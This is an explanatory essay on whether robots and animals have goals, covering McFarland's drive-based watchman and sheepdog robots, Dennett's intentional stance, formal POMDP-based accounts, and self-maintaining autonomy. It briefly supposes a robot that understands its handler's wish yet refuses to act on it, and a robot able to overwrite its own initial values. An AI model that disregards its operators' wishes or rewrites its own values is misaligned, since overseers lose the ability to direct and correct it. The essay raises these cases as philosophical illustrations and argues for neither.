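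In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. A thermostat is the standard machine example. As *The Things We Do* explains, the temperature someone sets becomes a signal inside the device. A comparator compares this signal with another for the actual temperature, and the system varies its output until the two match. Among animals, a young zebra finch is a good candidate. He memorises an adult's song before he can sing it, then practises for weeks until his own song resembles the one represented in his memory.

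In practice, an outsider can change a represented goal without rebuilding the agent. If someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 16, the same machinery works towards the new temperature. If the finch is raised with a different tutor, he will practise a different song. The moth has no comparable setting, so making it seek out bats would require rewiring the connection between its ears and its wings.

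Like McFarland, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky requires more than a reliable result. In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he considers Builder, an imaginary agent that keeps finding blocks and stacking them. Because a ball rolling downhill also persists, Minsky would not say that Builder wants a tower unless Builder contained something like an image or description of one. In *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, Wiegman (2020) argues that a goal representation must determine both how the agent selects its behaviour and what would count as success. Other motivational states can move an agent without doing both.

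### A bearer and a user

McFarland contrasts two views of beliefs, realism and functionalism, and uses both words in his own way. For a realist, a belief has to be identifiable, at least in principle, apart from the role it plays in the system. In the watchman, two products, a comparison and the distance from its post to the charger jointly play the role of "wanting a charged battery", but one can't point to any of them and call it the goal. For a functionalist such as Dennett, playing the role is enough. McFarland himself often finds that a functionalist reading accounts for what an animal does.

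For a realist, a belief is an explicit representation. *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* sets two conditions for such a representation. First, it needs a physically identifiable bearer of the information, which philosophers call a token, such as ink on paper, a voltage, or a pattern of activity in a group of neurons. Second, it needs an identifiable user of the information, "something, most likely someone". With a shopping list, the paper is the bearer and the shopper is the user. McFarland adds that the representation must not be simply part of a procedure.

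The cue-deficit rule shows that these conditions are harder to apply than they look. Computing the watchman's energy deficit requires a figure for a full battery, so its program may well contain the number 100. It is not obvious whether that number represents the goal of a full battery.

The robot never steers towards 100. In the worked example it goes back to work at 88 per cent, or at 82 if its patrols have piled up. But if an engineer lowers the stored number from 100 to 90, the whole cycle shifts down by 10 points, much as if the engineer had turned a dial. Every deficit is now 10 points smaller, so the robot leaves its post at 18 per cent instead of 28 and leaves the charger at 78 instead of 88.

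McFarland could answer that the number is only part of a subtraction procedure, but the thermostat's setting is likewise used only in a comparison. If a comparator counts as a user, the thermostat represents its goal and the watchman comes uncomfortably close to doing so. If the user must be *someone*, neither of them represents a goal, and nor does Shakey, which stored its goal as a sentence of logic. This stricter reading may also be circular, because being someone presumably involves having goals.

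McFarland seems to prefer the looser reading, at least for robots. In the extract published by Oxford University Press, he says that computer scientists have no trouble giving a robot explicit representations, and that the other aspects of mentality are the problem. On that reading, the drives view needs a clearer example than the watchman, such as Walter's tortoise. The tortoise's weakening battery changed how its amplifier responded to light, but the tortoise stored no number for a full charge.

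### How behaviour can be rational without being cognitive

McFarland reserves the word "cognitive" for processes that manipulate explicit representations. He does this because robots can reproduce a good deal of animal behaviour without them, so we can't tell from the behaviour whether an animal has them. Biologists who call any clever behaviour cognitive run into the frame-of-reference problem.

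McFarland's definition excludes much that psychologists would normally count as cognitive. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of her gaze to the ball stays constant. She reaches the landing point without having worked out where it would be. Under the definition, this need not be a cognitive process. Finding one's way home need not be one either, unless one consults a map on paper or in one's head. An Open University programme uses film of a fox and a rat to illustrate the idea of a cognitive map, a stored record of where food is. Their foraging is cognitive in McFarland's sense only if such a record exists and something in the animal uses it.

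He leaves open whether animals have explicit beliefs and goals. He grants that an animal that appears to teach its young "behaves as if it wants, hopes, or desires" the pupil to do something. He thinks there isn't yet enough evidence for a stronger claim, even about his own dog.

McFarland, however, applies the words "rational" and "intelligent" to behaviour regardless of what produced it. McFarland and Bösser judge whether behaviour is intelligent by its outcome, so we can learn as much from a bee that navigates accurately on a cloudy day as from a human reasoner. The outcome also depends on the surroundings. A robot watchman tuned for one building may behave intelligently there but stupidly in another where the charger is twice as far away, even though nothing inside the robot has changed.

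Behavior can therefore be rational or cognitive without being both. The moth's turn away from the bat is rational, but we need not suppose that it is cognitive. A planning robot with an out-of-date floor plan may use a cognitive process to derive a flawless route to a charger that somebody removed last week, but driving until the battery dies is not rational. So McFarland can agree with every number in the cue-deficit example and call the watchman's choices rational, yet still deny that it is goal-directed.

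### Did the second sheepdog understand?

McFarland's sheepdog robots raise a harder problem, because the goal belongs to the handler, who can only urge the robot to go faster or slower. The first model, type-I, matches its speed to the flock, since going too fast breaks up the flock by leaving some sheep behind, and going too slowly makes the flock lose momentum and perhaps head off in a new direction. McFarland describes this robot as an automaton that "can do no other", so urging it on won't make it abandon a lame sheep.

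The type-II robot did abandon one. McFarland asks whether it realised what its handler wanted, and compares it with his dog, Border. When Border hears a commotion outside, she comes to him instead of trying to get out by the door, gives a special yip and stares at him until he lets her out. He knows from the context what she is asking for, and it is tempting to think that the robot "somehow" understood its handler in the same way.

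A simpler mechanism would produce the same behavior. Suppose that each order to speed up adds 6 points to an urgency level that slowly falls over time, and that the robot stops counting the slowest animal as part of the flock when the level exceeds 10. After the first order, the level is 6 and the robot speeds up only slightly. If the second order comes soon enough, the level reaches nearly 12, and the robot stops counting the lame sheep, speeds up and rounds up the rest. The robot has no internal representation of the handler's wishes, or even of lameness.

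One could distinguish this robot from one that understood by changing the handler's reason for hurrying. If a storm is coming, an old ewe is trailing, and the handler wants every animal under cover, the urgency robot will abandon the ewe, whereas a robot that understood, and could detect the storm, should keep her in the flock. Or if the lame sheep recovers and catches up on its own, the urgency robot will count it as part of the flock again once the urgency has faded, but a robot that thought its handler wanted this sheep left out should turn it away.

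Passing such tests would make understanding more plausible, but an engineer could get the robot to pass them by adding one rule for storms and another for returning sheep. A realist would also require the robot to have and use an internal state that represents the handler's desire to leave this particular sheep behind. If researchers changed that state to refer to a different sheep, the robot should leave that one behind instead.

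Even this might reveal only the robot's own goal of a flock without sheep number seven, and nothing about the handler. A robot that represents the handler's wish separately could register the wish and refuse to act on it. Obedience is therefore a poor measure of understanding. For all the handler can tell, a type-I robot might represent what he wants perfectly well but be unable to act on it because keeping the flock together always takes priority.

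Work on imitation suggests what such a representation might involve. Infants sometimes copy an adult's exact movements and sometimes only the adult's goal, depending on the circumstances. *Rational imitation for robots* (Winfield and Vanderelst, 2017) presents a formal model, based on a difference in costs, meant to make robots similarly selective. To copy only the goal, a robot has to keep it separate from the movements that achieved it. A sheepdog robot that separated the goal of its handler's orders from the movements they called for would be a better candidate for understanding than one with a store of urgency, and its designer could point to the handler's goal in the program.

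### The argument that a designer programmed the goal after all

An engineer might object that the designer chose the strengths of the watchman's drives so that it would keep its battery charged without neglecting its work. On this view, the designer programmed the goal, and it hardly matters that no line of code states it.

*Tin men in pinnies* (1995), a Times Higher Education review by the Edinburgh robotics researcher Benedict St Johnston, summarises McFarland and Bösser's account of how a designer's costs get into a robot. The robot has an internal value system for weighing the costs and benefits of each activity against those of the others. The designer writes a utility function for each concern, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and combines these functions into one goal function. McFarland and Bösser's book also explains how to tell whether the resulting behaviour will be stable.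 The costs depend on the robot's intended role. For a robot watchman, they would include what a burglar takes and what a technician charges to revive the robot when its battery is flat.

Those costs would enter the derivation of the cue-deficit rule where it gives each deficit *d* a cost of *d*². If the owner cares more about some deficits than others, the designer can give each one a weight *w*, so that its cost is *w* × *d*². The same steps then lead to *w* × deficit × cue. The watchman in the earlier example had a weight of 1 for both energy and work.

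Suppose the designer keeps the energy weight at 1 but raises the work weight to 1.25 because the owner has been burgled. The product for work at a quiet post rises from 36 to 45. With the charger's cue at 0.5, the robot now leaves only when its energy deficit passes 90, with less than 10 per cent of its charge left. If the trip takes 12 per cent, it will stop in the corridor. With a work weight of 0.75, the product is 27 and the robot leaves with 46 per cent of its charge left. With a weight of 2, the product is 72 and the robot would leave only at a deficit above 144. The deficit cannot exceed 100, so the robot stays at its post until the battery is flat.

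The engineer is right that a designer who adjusts the weights until the robot gets home in time has programmed the goal, even if nobody chose the figures of 28 and 88 per cent.

It doesn't follow that the robot represents the goal. The designer had the burglar and the technician's bill in mind, but the robot received only a multiplier. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) makes a similar distinction between the mere function of a behaviour and true goals. A function is an end that the agent's mind doesn't represent and that doesn't regulate what the agent does, while true goals are representations that drive behaviour. If the makers of a robot floor cleaner wanted clean floors, clean floors are its function, even though the robot may have no way of telling whether a room is clean.

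It is also risky to infer from a robot's behaviour what its designer meant it to minimise. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* considers adding exceptions to a utility function until it matches everything a robot does, including its response to holograms. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve and concludes that the robot isn't maximising or minimising anything.

### Evolved and learned drive strengths

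The strongest reply to the engineer is the example of animals. A gull's hunger and its tendency to stay on its eggs also have strengths, and these suit the harm it would suffer from starving or losing the eggs. No designer chose these strengths; they evolved because gulls whose drives were less well balanced left fewer offspring. Allen and Bekoff (1994) argue that biologists can speak of function and design in nature without appealing, even indirectly, to the motives of a conscious designer.

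Two controllers could have identical circuits even if an engineer designed one and the other evolved without anybody choosing what to select for. Only the first would have a programmed goal, but because the circuits are identical, either both represent a charged battery or neither does. The engineer's argument is about the difference in their histories, while McFarland's question is about what they have in common.

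McFarland and Bösser blur the contrast between the two histories by treating the marketplace as an evolutionary process too. McFarland insists that nobody will buy a robot that doesn't pay for itself. If owners return robot watchmen that leave their posts too readily, later models will have different drive strengths, even if no designer works out why the old ones were wrong. St Johnston thought the analogy was unproductive, and wondered whether it was a veiled insult to roboticists for relying on blind trial and error. But it does show that a designer can choose a good drive strength without understanding why it works.

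Learned controllers are a less convincing reply. If a robot adjusts its own drive strengths, the designer no longer chooses them, but somebody usually chose what counts as an improvement, as Steels did when he made energy the measure of success. McFarland accepts this, and argues in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* that a robot accountable for its behaviour would need values of its own. He says it could learn these values, but only by starting from others that it couldn't change. That condition looks too strong, because an engineer could build a robot able to overwrite even its initial values, though this might be unwise. The initial values would still explain how the learning began, but after enough changes they might be a poor guide to what the robot does.

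### Consequences that emerge only in action

St Johnston complained mostly about what the book leaves out. McFarland and Bösser's example is a house-cleaning robot that divides its time between recharging, washing and putting away dishes, cleaning floors and cleaning windows, but they don't explain how to break these jobs down into modules simple enough for the robots of the time. Such a breakdown would also be a problem for the value system, because cleaning a house would take many simple skills. Even with four activities the goal function is complicated and slow to compute, and McFarland and Bösser acknowledge that the robot can consider only a few activities at once. They propose a review procedure to cut down the candidates but, according to St Johnston, never explain how one could work.

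He also noticed that the only real robot behaviour in the book comes on its last page, as an example of emergent functionality, a useful result of several behaviours interacting. He asked how a robot could assess the consequences of behaviours like that.

Steels's robot in Brussels shows the difficulty. It stops in the charging station because one process subtracts as much from the wheel speed as another adds. A cost-benefit calculation would need a value for the first process, which subtracts speed as the charger's signal grows. That process doesn't charge the robot by itself, and it does nothing in a room without a charger. Its benefit depends on the other processes and on the arena, so a robot that valued its processes one at a time would miss that benefit.

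A robot could store "the battery is full" as a goal, with the bearer and user that McFarland requires of a representation, and still be unable to predict which mixture of its processes would fill the battery. It would need a model of how its own parts interact with the room. Spier and McFarland tested agents that forecast only their deficits after a single trip, and even then one version did badly.

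The objection is weaker if the robot never has to make the assessment. A designer can let the watchman run for a month, count the burglaries and flat batteries, and adjust the weights. Natural selection does something similar, with whole lives as the trials. In both cases the drive strengths come to reflect consequences that nothing in the agent predicted. But this reply also limits what the engineer can claim, because a designer who works by trial and error finds out what the robot does by watching it. The designer of the watchman that cut its recharging short at 82 per cent when its patrols had piled up wanted a charged battery and a guarded building, and may never have thought about backlogs.

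## The view that a goal is whatever the intentional stance finds

A designer who has to watch a robot to learn what it does is in much the same position as the robot's owner. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that both can find out, without opening the machine, whether it has beliefs and desires. They should treat it as a rational agent that has them and see how well they can then predict its behavior.

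### Three predictions about one robot

Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) had distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. His example was a chess-playing computer, but the stances work just as well for the night watchman robot with 18 per cent of its charge left and an intruder in view.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the robot's physical state and the laws of nature. She would measure the battery's voltage, the state of every transistor, the light reaching the camera and the grip of the tyres, and calculate what happens next. This works in principle for any machine, but for a computer it would take an impractical amount of measurement and arithmetic. In practice, people use the physical stance when something has gone wrong. For example, only the physical stance lets an observer foresee that the robot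 will park on dead contacts and run flat if someone has unplugged the charger. The prediction fails if she has missed a relevant fact, such as the charger being unplugged.

An engineer who takes the design stance ignores what the robot is made of and assumes that every part does its job. If she knows the cue-deficit rule, she can predict that the robot will leave just by comparing its two products, 41 for energy and 40 for work. She has to know the design, but not in full detail, just as anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Her prediction fails if a part breaks. For example, if a worn gauge reads 30 per cent when the battery holds 18, the robot will stay with the intruder.

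The owner, who has never seen the program, can take the intentional stance. He assumes that the robot is rational, so it ought to believe that there is an intruder, that its battery is at 18 per cent, and that the charger is down the corridor. It also ought to want to catch intruders and to be fit for work tomorrow. The remaining charge won't cover both a chase and the trip home, so he predicts that it will go home. He is right, and in this building he will be right whenever there is an intruder, because 20 per cent is also the charge at which the smaller of the robot's two products becomes the larger.

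The owner's prediction took him almost no effort, but it is the most likely of the three to fail. A broken part or a weakness in the design can make it false. Suppose someone moves the charger to the far end of the building, so that the trip takes 20 per cent of the battery and the charger's cue falls to 0.4. A rational watchman would now need 28 per cent, 8 for the chase and 20 for the trip home, so the owner expects it to give up on the intruder below that level. The real robot never gives up, as the engineer could have predicted from the rule. Even a flat battery gives a product of only 100 × 0.4 = 40, which equals the product for work but doesn't exceed it.

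### Reliably and voluminously

In 1971 Dennett made a modest claim for the intentional stance, that it was useful for prediction. He argued that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best to work out which move was strongest and expect the computer to make it. Calling the computer's information "beliefs" made no difference to this calculation. An opponent could refuse to treat the computer as rational, but would then lose.

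By 1981 Dennett had strengthened the claim, holding that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". Many predictions about the watchman would therefore have to come true regularly, such as where it goes after a noise, when it breaks off a patrol, and what it does when the usual corridor is blocked.

Dennett meant this to avoid a choice between two views of belief. On one view, a belief is an internal fact, like a virus, and observers can only guess whether someone has it until they look inside. On the other, whether someone has a belief depends on who is judging, as it does with style. He thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by using the predictive strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success.

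The objective part is a pattern in behaviour. In a passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett contrasts an Earthling, who predicts people from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts the physical paths by which the prediction comes true. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional strategy. Human affairs contain patterns that persist when the physical details vary, and we can identify them using the vocabulary of belief and desire. The watchman robot's trips home are a small example. There is a chair in the corridor one night and a wet floor on another, and the wheels never turn in quite the same way twice, yet the robot ends up on its charger. Someone who recorded only the wheel movements could miss that pattern.

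The strategy also has rules that stop an observer from attributing whatever he likes. The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the system *ought* to have, given its situation and needs. The observer can attribute a false belief only if it arose from a special history of mostly true beliefs. The owner may say that the robot falsely believes the unplugged charger is working, because it has charged there every night so far, but no such history would justify attributing a false belief about the weather.

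### Beliefs that are only implicit

In his 2009 review of McFarland's *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, Dennett sided with the functionalists in McFarland's division between functionalists and realists. He described functionalists as more relaxed than realists, and willing to attribute beliefs that are only implicit in the design and functioning of the larger system. On this view, the watchman can want a charged battery even though no single part of it is the goal.

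In his friendly review, Dennett agreed that we should treat natural selection as a mindless designer and that a science of mind has to go by what a system can do. He said McFarland's definition of "cognitive" was demanding and departed from standard usage, but thought it might be best to adopt it.

Dennett gives his reasons for not requiring an explicit token in the earlier papers. People are used to putting their beliefs into words, so they easily come to imagine all beliefs as sentences stored in the head. But language often makes our states of mind more precise than they were. Dennett's example is a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. McFarland's conditions raised a similar puzzle about the watchman, whose program may contain the number 100 although the robot goes back to work at 88 per cent. On Dennett's view, there may be no answer to which of these levels the robot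 "really" wants, and its owner can predict its behaviour well without one.

Despite their different labels, McFarland and Dennett both hold that a system must use information, not just store it, to possess it. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read doesn't have the knowledge in it. McFarland also requires that one be able to point to the thing used. This matters a good deal to an engineer who wants to change the robot's goal, but much less to an owner who only wants to know where it will be at midnight.

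### The objection that every behaviour fits some goal

Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and even to lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". A critic will ask what it could not be applied to.

The mathematics supports the critic. An agent maximises a utility function if none of its other options would have scored higher. If a function gives every outcome a zero, everything maximises it, even an inanimate object. A more specific function gives the watchman a point whenever it does what it actually does, and nothing otherwise. This function fits the watchman and no robot that behaves differently, but we can write it down only after recording the behaviour. If some goal is bound to fit, we learn nothing about the robot by finding one.

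The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* raises the same problem in a less contrived way. The theory that it wants less blue in the world predicts its actions very well until it meets the hologram. The theory also fails when someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it afterwards, and it shoots at yellow things. One could revise the goal to cover both cases, but only by already knowing what the robot does in them. The essay concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor", and that the goal belonged to whoever had the robot built.

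Dennett doesn't have to defend the blue-minimising theory, because it fails his own test once it stops predicting behaviour. But the theory passed that test until someone used a hologram projector, which is a problem for his view.

The hologram does not prove that the robot has no goal. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai imagines a robot that behaves identically but does choose by consequences. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. It too would keep shooting the hologram, because its model cannot represent a projector. The same failure can therefore be explained by a missing goal or by very poor beliefs.

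### Simplicity, predictive gain and new conditions

Accepting only simple goals helps only if a goal must also rule something out, because the simplest function of all gives everything a zero. The requirement would exclude the function made to fit the watchman. With 101 levels of charge, an intruder present or absent, and the robot at its post or at the charger, that function needs 404 separate entries, whereas "keep the battery charged and the building guarded" is one short phrase. But the cue-deficit rule is about as short as that goal and correctly predicts what the robot does when the charger is moved, so a preference for short descriptions favours the design stance here.

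A better question is what the intentional stance adds to the predictions one could make without it. Saying that the doorstop "wants" to stay where it is adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay there. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) make a similar distinction between a thermostat, where talk of wants adds nothing to the ordinary account of how it works, and Dennett's chess computer, which was practically unpredictable without such talk. On this standard, though, whether a system has a goal depends on who is predicting its behavior. The watchman has a goal for its owner, who predicts it much better by taking the stance, but not for the engineer, whose predictions would be no better and in one building would be worse.

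Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a condition that depends less on the observer's ignorance. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Their common feature is that in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat has one mechanism for closing its switch, and that mechanism already covers every case the supposed desire would explain. The watchman as described so far is closer to the thermostat. If it also dimmed its lamps when its charge was low, took shorter routes, and rolled into the path of a technician who carried spare batteries, each through a separate mechanism, then even the engineer could learn something from "it wants to save its battery" that no single circuit diagram shows.

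Predicting behaviour in new conditions is the most demanding standard, and the theories about both robots do badly on it. The blue-minimising theory fails when the hologram appears, and the owner's theory of the watchman fails when the charger moves. A defender can always revise the theory afterwards. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first suppose that he hadn't heard, or that he cared about something else, and question his rationality only as a last resort. The owner can likewise say that the watchman didn't realise how far away the charger was. That revision is justified if it lets him predict the next night correctly, but not if he needs a new one each time.

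According to Dennett, we can expect the intentional stance to carry over to new conditions if the system is well designed. If we found things moving about and multiplying on a distant planet, we could work out their dangers and needs and use these to predict their behaviour, provided that natural selection had shaped them. The watchman is well designed only for the building it was tuned for, so its owner has very little reason to expect sensible behaviour anywhere else.

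### Beliefs and goals that fit a machine's states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo give the intentional stance a mathematical form that depends on consistency instead of predictive success. They assume that we already know exactly how a system works inside, and ask whether we can read its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions without contradicting ourselves.

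The system is a simple machine with a set of internal states. At each step it receives an input and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. Its output depends only on its current state.

The theorist supplies the goal by specifying a decision problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in one of several states. For each state and action, the POMDP defines a reward and the probability of every possible next state and sensor reading. The agent should collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. Because it can't see the world's state, it has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and it should update that belief using Bayes' theorem after each reading.

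A machine solves the problem if some assignment of beliefs to its states meets two conditions:

- When the machine moves to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' theorem gives, starting from the old belief, the action taken and the input received.
- In every state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state. In symbols, ω(*m*) = π\*(ψ(*m*)), where *m* is the state, ψ(*m*) the belief assigned to it, ω(*m*) the output, and π\* the rule that gives the best action for any belief.

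A machine with two states is enough to meet both. Suppose a simple watchman sits on its charger, and once a minute a detector either beeps or stays silent. A beep puts the machine in state B, where it outputs "investigate", and silence puts it in state S, where it outputs "charge". The theorist supplies the following problem. Each minute there is a 50 per cent chance of an intruder, regardless of earlier minutes, and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time. Investigating when there is an intruder or charging when there is none earns 1 point, and mistakes earn nothing.

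After a beep, the probability of an intruder should be (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. After silence, it should be 0.1. If we assign these beliefs to B and S, the first condition holds, because every minute starts afresh and only the latest signal matters. In B, investigating has an expected reward of 0.9 and charging 0.1, and in S the rewards are reversed. The actions don't affect later minutes, so the machine always takes the best action and the second condition holds too. Biehl and Virgo would call this machine, paired with this problem, an agent, although it only responds to its last input.

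The same machine fits quite different problems. Suppose we interpret it as wanting to inspect *empty* rooms and as taking a beep to be a 90 per cent reliable sign that the room is empty. The calculations are exactly the same as before. The real detector can't rule this interpretation out, because the beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, not correct. The rewards can't rule it out either, because they exist only in the interpretation and the machine never observes them. If ties count as best, every machine also fits a trivial interpretation in which the world has only one possible state and every action earns zero, because the belief never has to change and no action is better than another.

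The machine in Biehl and Virgo's own example has a memory. They built it from a decision problem that Edward Sondik had already solved. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the world is in the first of two states. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From 0.5, a sensor reading of 2 moves the number to 0.12, so the machine stays with action 2. A second such reading moves the number to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1. These are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives, but the machine only applies fixed formulas and compares the result with a fixed threshold, because Sondik had already done any deliberation the problem required.

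Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example of what an answer could look like, and they accept only exact Bayesian updating. Oddly, this means that the two-state watchman passes their test, while a person who reasons well but approximately would fail it for most interesting problems.

### Goals read from behaviour alone

Virgo then developed a version closer to Dennett's with two colleagues in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). The theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but nothing about its internal workings. The theorist imagines an environment for the system, together with a success signal that the system can't see. The system behaves as if it were rational if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once. The beliefs and the goal are both part of this imagined environment and can't easily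 be separated, for the reason shown by the watchman that might be looking for intruders or for empty rooms.

They accept the triviality objection in full: every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. Requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the *only* best one would exclude the function that gives everything a zero, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that the systems with such a goal are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. The requirement therefore admits both the cue-deficit watchman and a doorstop, but excludes a house sentry that really patrols at random, as Everett's was meant to, even though it is sensible to be unpredictable to burglars.

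More surprisingly, the beliefs attributed to a robot can change even when it gets no new evidence. Suppose a robot has two chances to press the correct one of two buttons, gets no feedback, and starts with a 70 per cent probability that the left button is correct. Its best plan is to press left and then right. After the first press, an onlooker has learned nothing and still puts 70 per cent on the left button, but the second press looks like the act of a robot that is certain the right button is correct. The robot is still choosing sensibly. The second press matters only if the first one failed, so the robot should choose as though it did. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They also show that one can always choose a different attribution, with the same chances of success, whose beliefs change in the ordinary Bayesian way, so even a complete record of behaviour doesn't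 settle which beliefs the robot has.

Limits on memory bring the mathematics closer to reactive agents. In a simple example, a robot watchman with no memory patrols a corridor with two identical doors, and its charger is behind the second. It misses the charger if it always turns at a door, because it takes the first one, and also if it never turns. If it turns with probability *p* at each door, it reaches the charger with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*, which peaks at a quarter when *p* is a half. Tossing a coin at each door is therefore the single best policy open to it. McGregor and colleagues build a similar case from a game-theory puzzle about an absent-minded driver. So behaviour that looks aimless can be uniquely right for an agent that can't remember, but a theorist who assumed unlimited memory would find no goal for which it was the only best policy.

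This framework does not distinguish a reactive agent from a deliberating one. A watchman that plans every move and one that looks up the same moves in a table respond identically to every input, so they count as the same system. McGregor and colleagues take no position on whether a "true" agent needs more than rational-looking behaviour, but they doubt that anyone could tell agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

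### When people take the stance towards robots

Psychologists have studied the people who take the intentional stance. Thellman and Ziemke complained that these studies tended to conflate four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people attribute to them, and whether attributing those states helps people predict what robots will do. People say that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks who steal his popcorn, for example, without thinking that he has a mind. Dennett's claim depends on the last question, which hardly anyone had tested by 2019.

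To test it, they recommend a task that psychologists devised to study how people reason about one another's beliefs. For the watchman, a participant would see the robot leave its charger, see somebody move the charger while the robot was away, and then predict where the robot will go when its battery runs low. Someone who attributes a false belief to the robot will predict that it will go to the charger's old location. Researchers can then compare the predictions with what the robot does.

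Most of the existing evidence is about attribution, and it suggests that people readily take the intentional stance. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues explained the three stances to people and asked which one they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. People were more likely to prefer the intentional stance when the chair reacted to events than when it moved in a regular cycle. Walter's tortoises, like all reactive agents, reacted to events, so it isn't surprising that they charmed their visitors. The preference is therefore poor evidence that a machine does anything more sophisticated than react.

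Brain scans seem to support the opposite conclusion. Chaminade and colleagues had people play rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy, and a random number generator. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human opponent. The researchers concluded that people had not taken the intentional stance towards the robot. Thellman and Ziemke object that the experiment manipulated what people believed about their opponent, and people can attribute mental states to things they believe have none.

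The most developed questionnaire, InStance, shows people 34 short photo sequences of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent is looking away. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment", and the average slider position gives a score from 0 to 100.

Datteri argues that such methods capture only half of the intentional stance, because they measure whether people attribute mental states to a robot but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them. His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen, where its docking station is, after its battery light comes on. Two people may agree that it wants to recharge and believes the station is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most rational given that belief and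 desire. The other thinks it follows a rule that whenever it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. They could give identical answers on a questionnaire and still expect different behaviour. If the night watchman's owners moved its charger to the far end of the building, only the person who thought the robot rational would count on it to leave earlier.

People can also call an agent's behaviour rational without attributing mental states to the agent. The psychologist John Anderson explains behaviour by asking what would be optimal in a given environment. Datteri notes that on this approach a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room warm without desiring anything. Anderson accepts that any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so he wants outside constraints on which goal a researcher may choose.

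Datteri takes an experiment on 12-month-old infants by Gergely and colleagues as a model of how to test the missing half. One group repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach a point. Another group saw the ball take the same path when the obstacle was not in its way. Then the experimenters removed the obstacle. Infants from the first group were more surprised when the ball curved as before than when it went straight, although the curve was the only path they had seen. They apparently expected the ball to take the most sensible route.

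The experimenters could define a sensible route as the shortest one that avoids obstacles. Dennett has never offered a general definition of rationality. "What then do I say rationality is?" he wrote, in a passage that Datteri quotes. "I don't say." A similar experiment with a recharging robot would need a standard for when the robot should stop work, which is much harder to define than the shortest route around an obstacle.

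## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Some philosophers and roboticists hold that a goal belongs to a system only if the system's activity keeps that system in existence, because only then do success and failure make a difference to it. The night watchman robot has nothing to lose from a burglary or a flat battery, so its owner would have to decide how many burglaries to accept to avoid a flat battery. On this view, the robot has no goals of its own, even if a designer coded one and an observer can predict its behaviour perfectly.

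### A bacterium and a battery

A bacterium uses food for energy and building material. It makes enzymes that help build a membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away. These parts wear out, so the bacterium has to keep replacing them. If it goes without food for long enough, the membrane fails and the bacterium no longer exists.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, call a system autonomous if each of its processes depends on at least one of the others and together they keep the system distinct from its surroundings. Such a system is also precarious, meaning its processes would tend to run down if separated, even under the same physical conditions.

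A watchman with a flat battery just stops in the corridor. Its wheels, sensors and program are still there, and a technician who carries it to the charger a month later can set it going again. An empty battery stops the robot but does not undo it. The robot does decay, since tyres perish and contacts corrode, but recharging repairs none of this, whereas feeding is how a bacterium gets the means to repair itself. (Some bacteria survive for years without food as dormant spores, so precariousness probably comes in degrees.)

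Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that a system that cannot regenerate itself can only follow its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". This applies even to an artificially evolved robot that keeps its battery charged from an energy source nobody had considered, because the designer still chose the goal.

### Mistakes without minds

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that goal-directed activity is normative, meaning that it can go right or wrong, but need not involve a mind. On this view, things would be able to go well or badly for a bacterium, even though it presumably has no wishes.

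One of their examples is blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein that blood touches when a vessel tears. Platelets can meet the same sequence on a fatty plaque inside an artery, where there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery. That clot is a mistake, even though it involves no false belief. Clotting can also start too late or go on too long.

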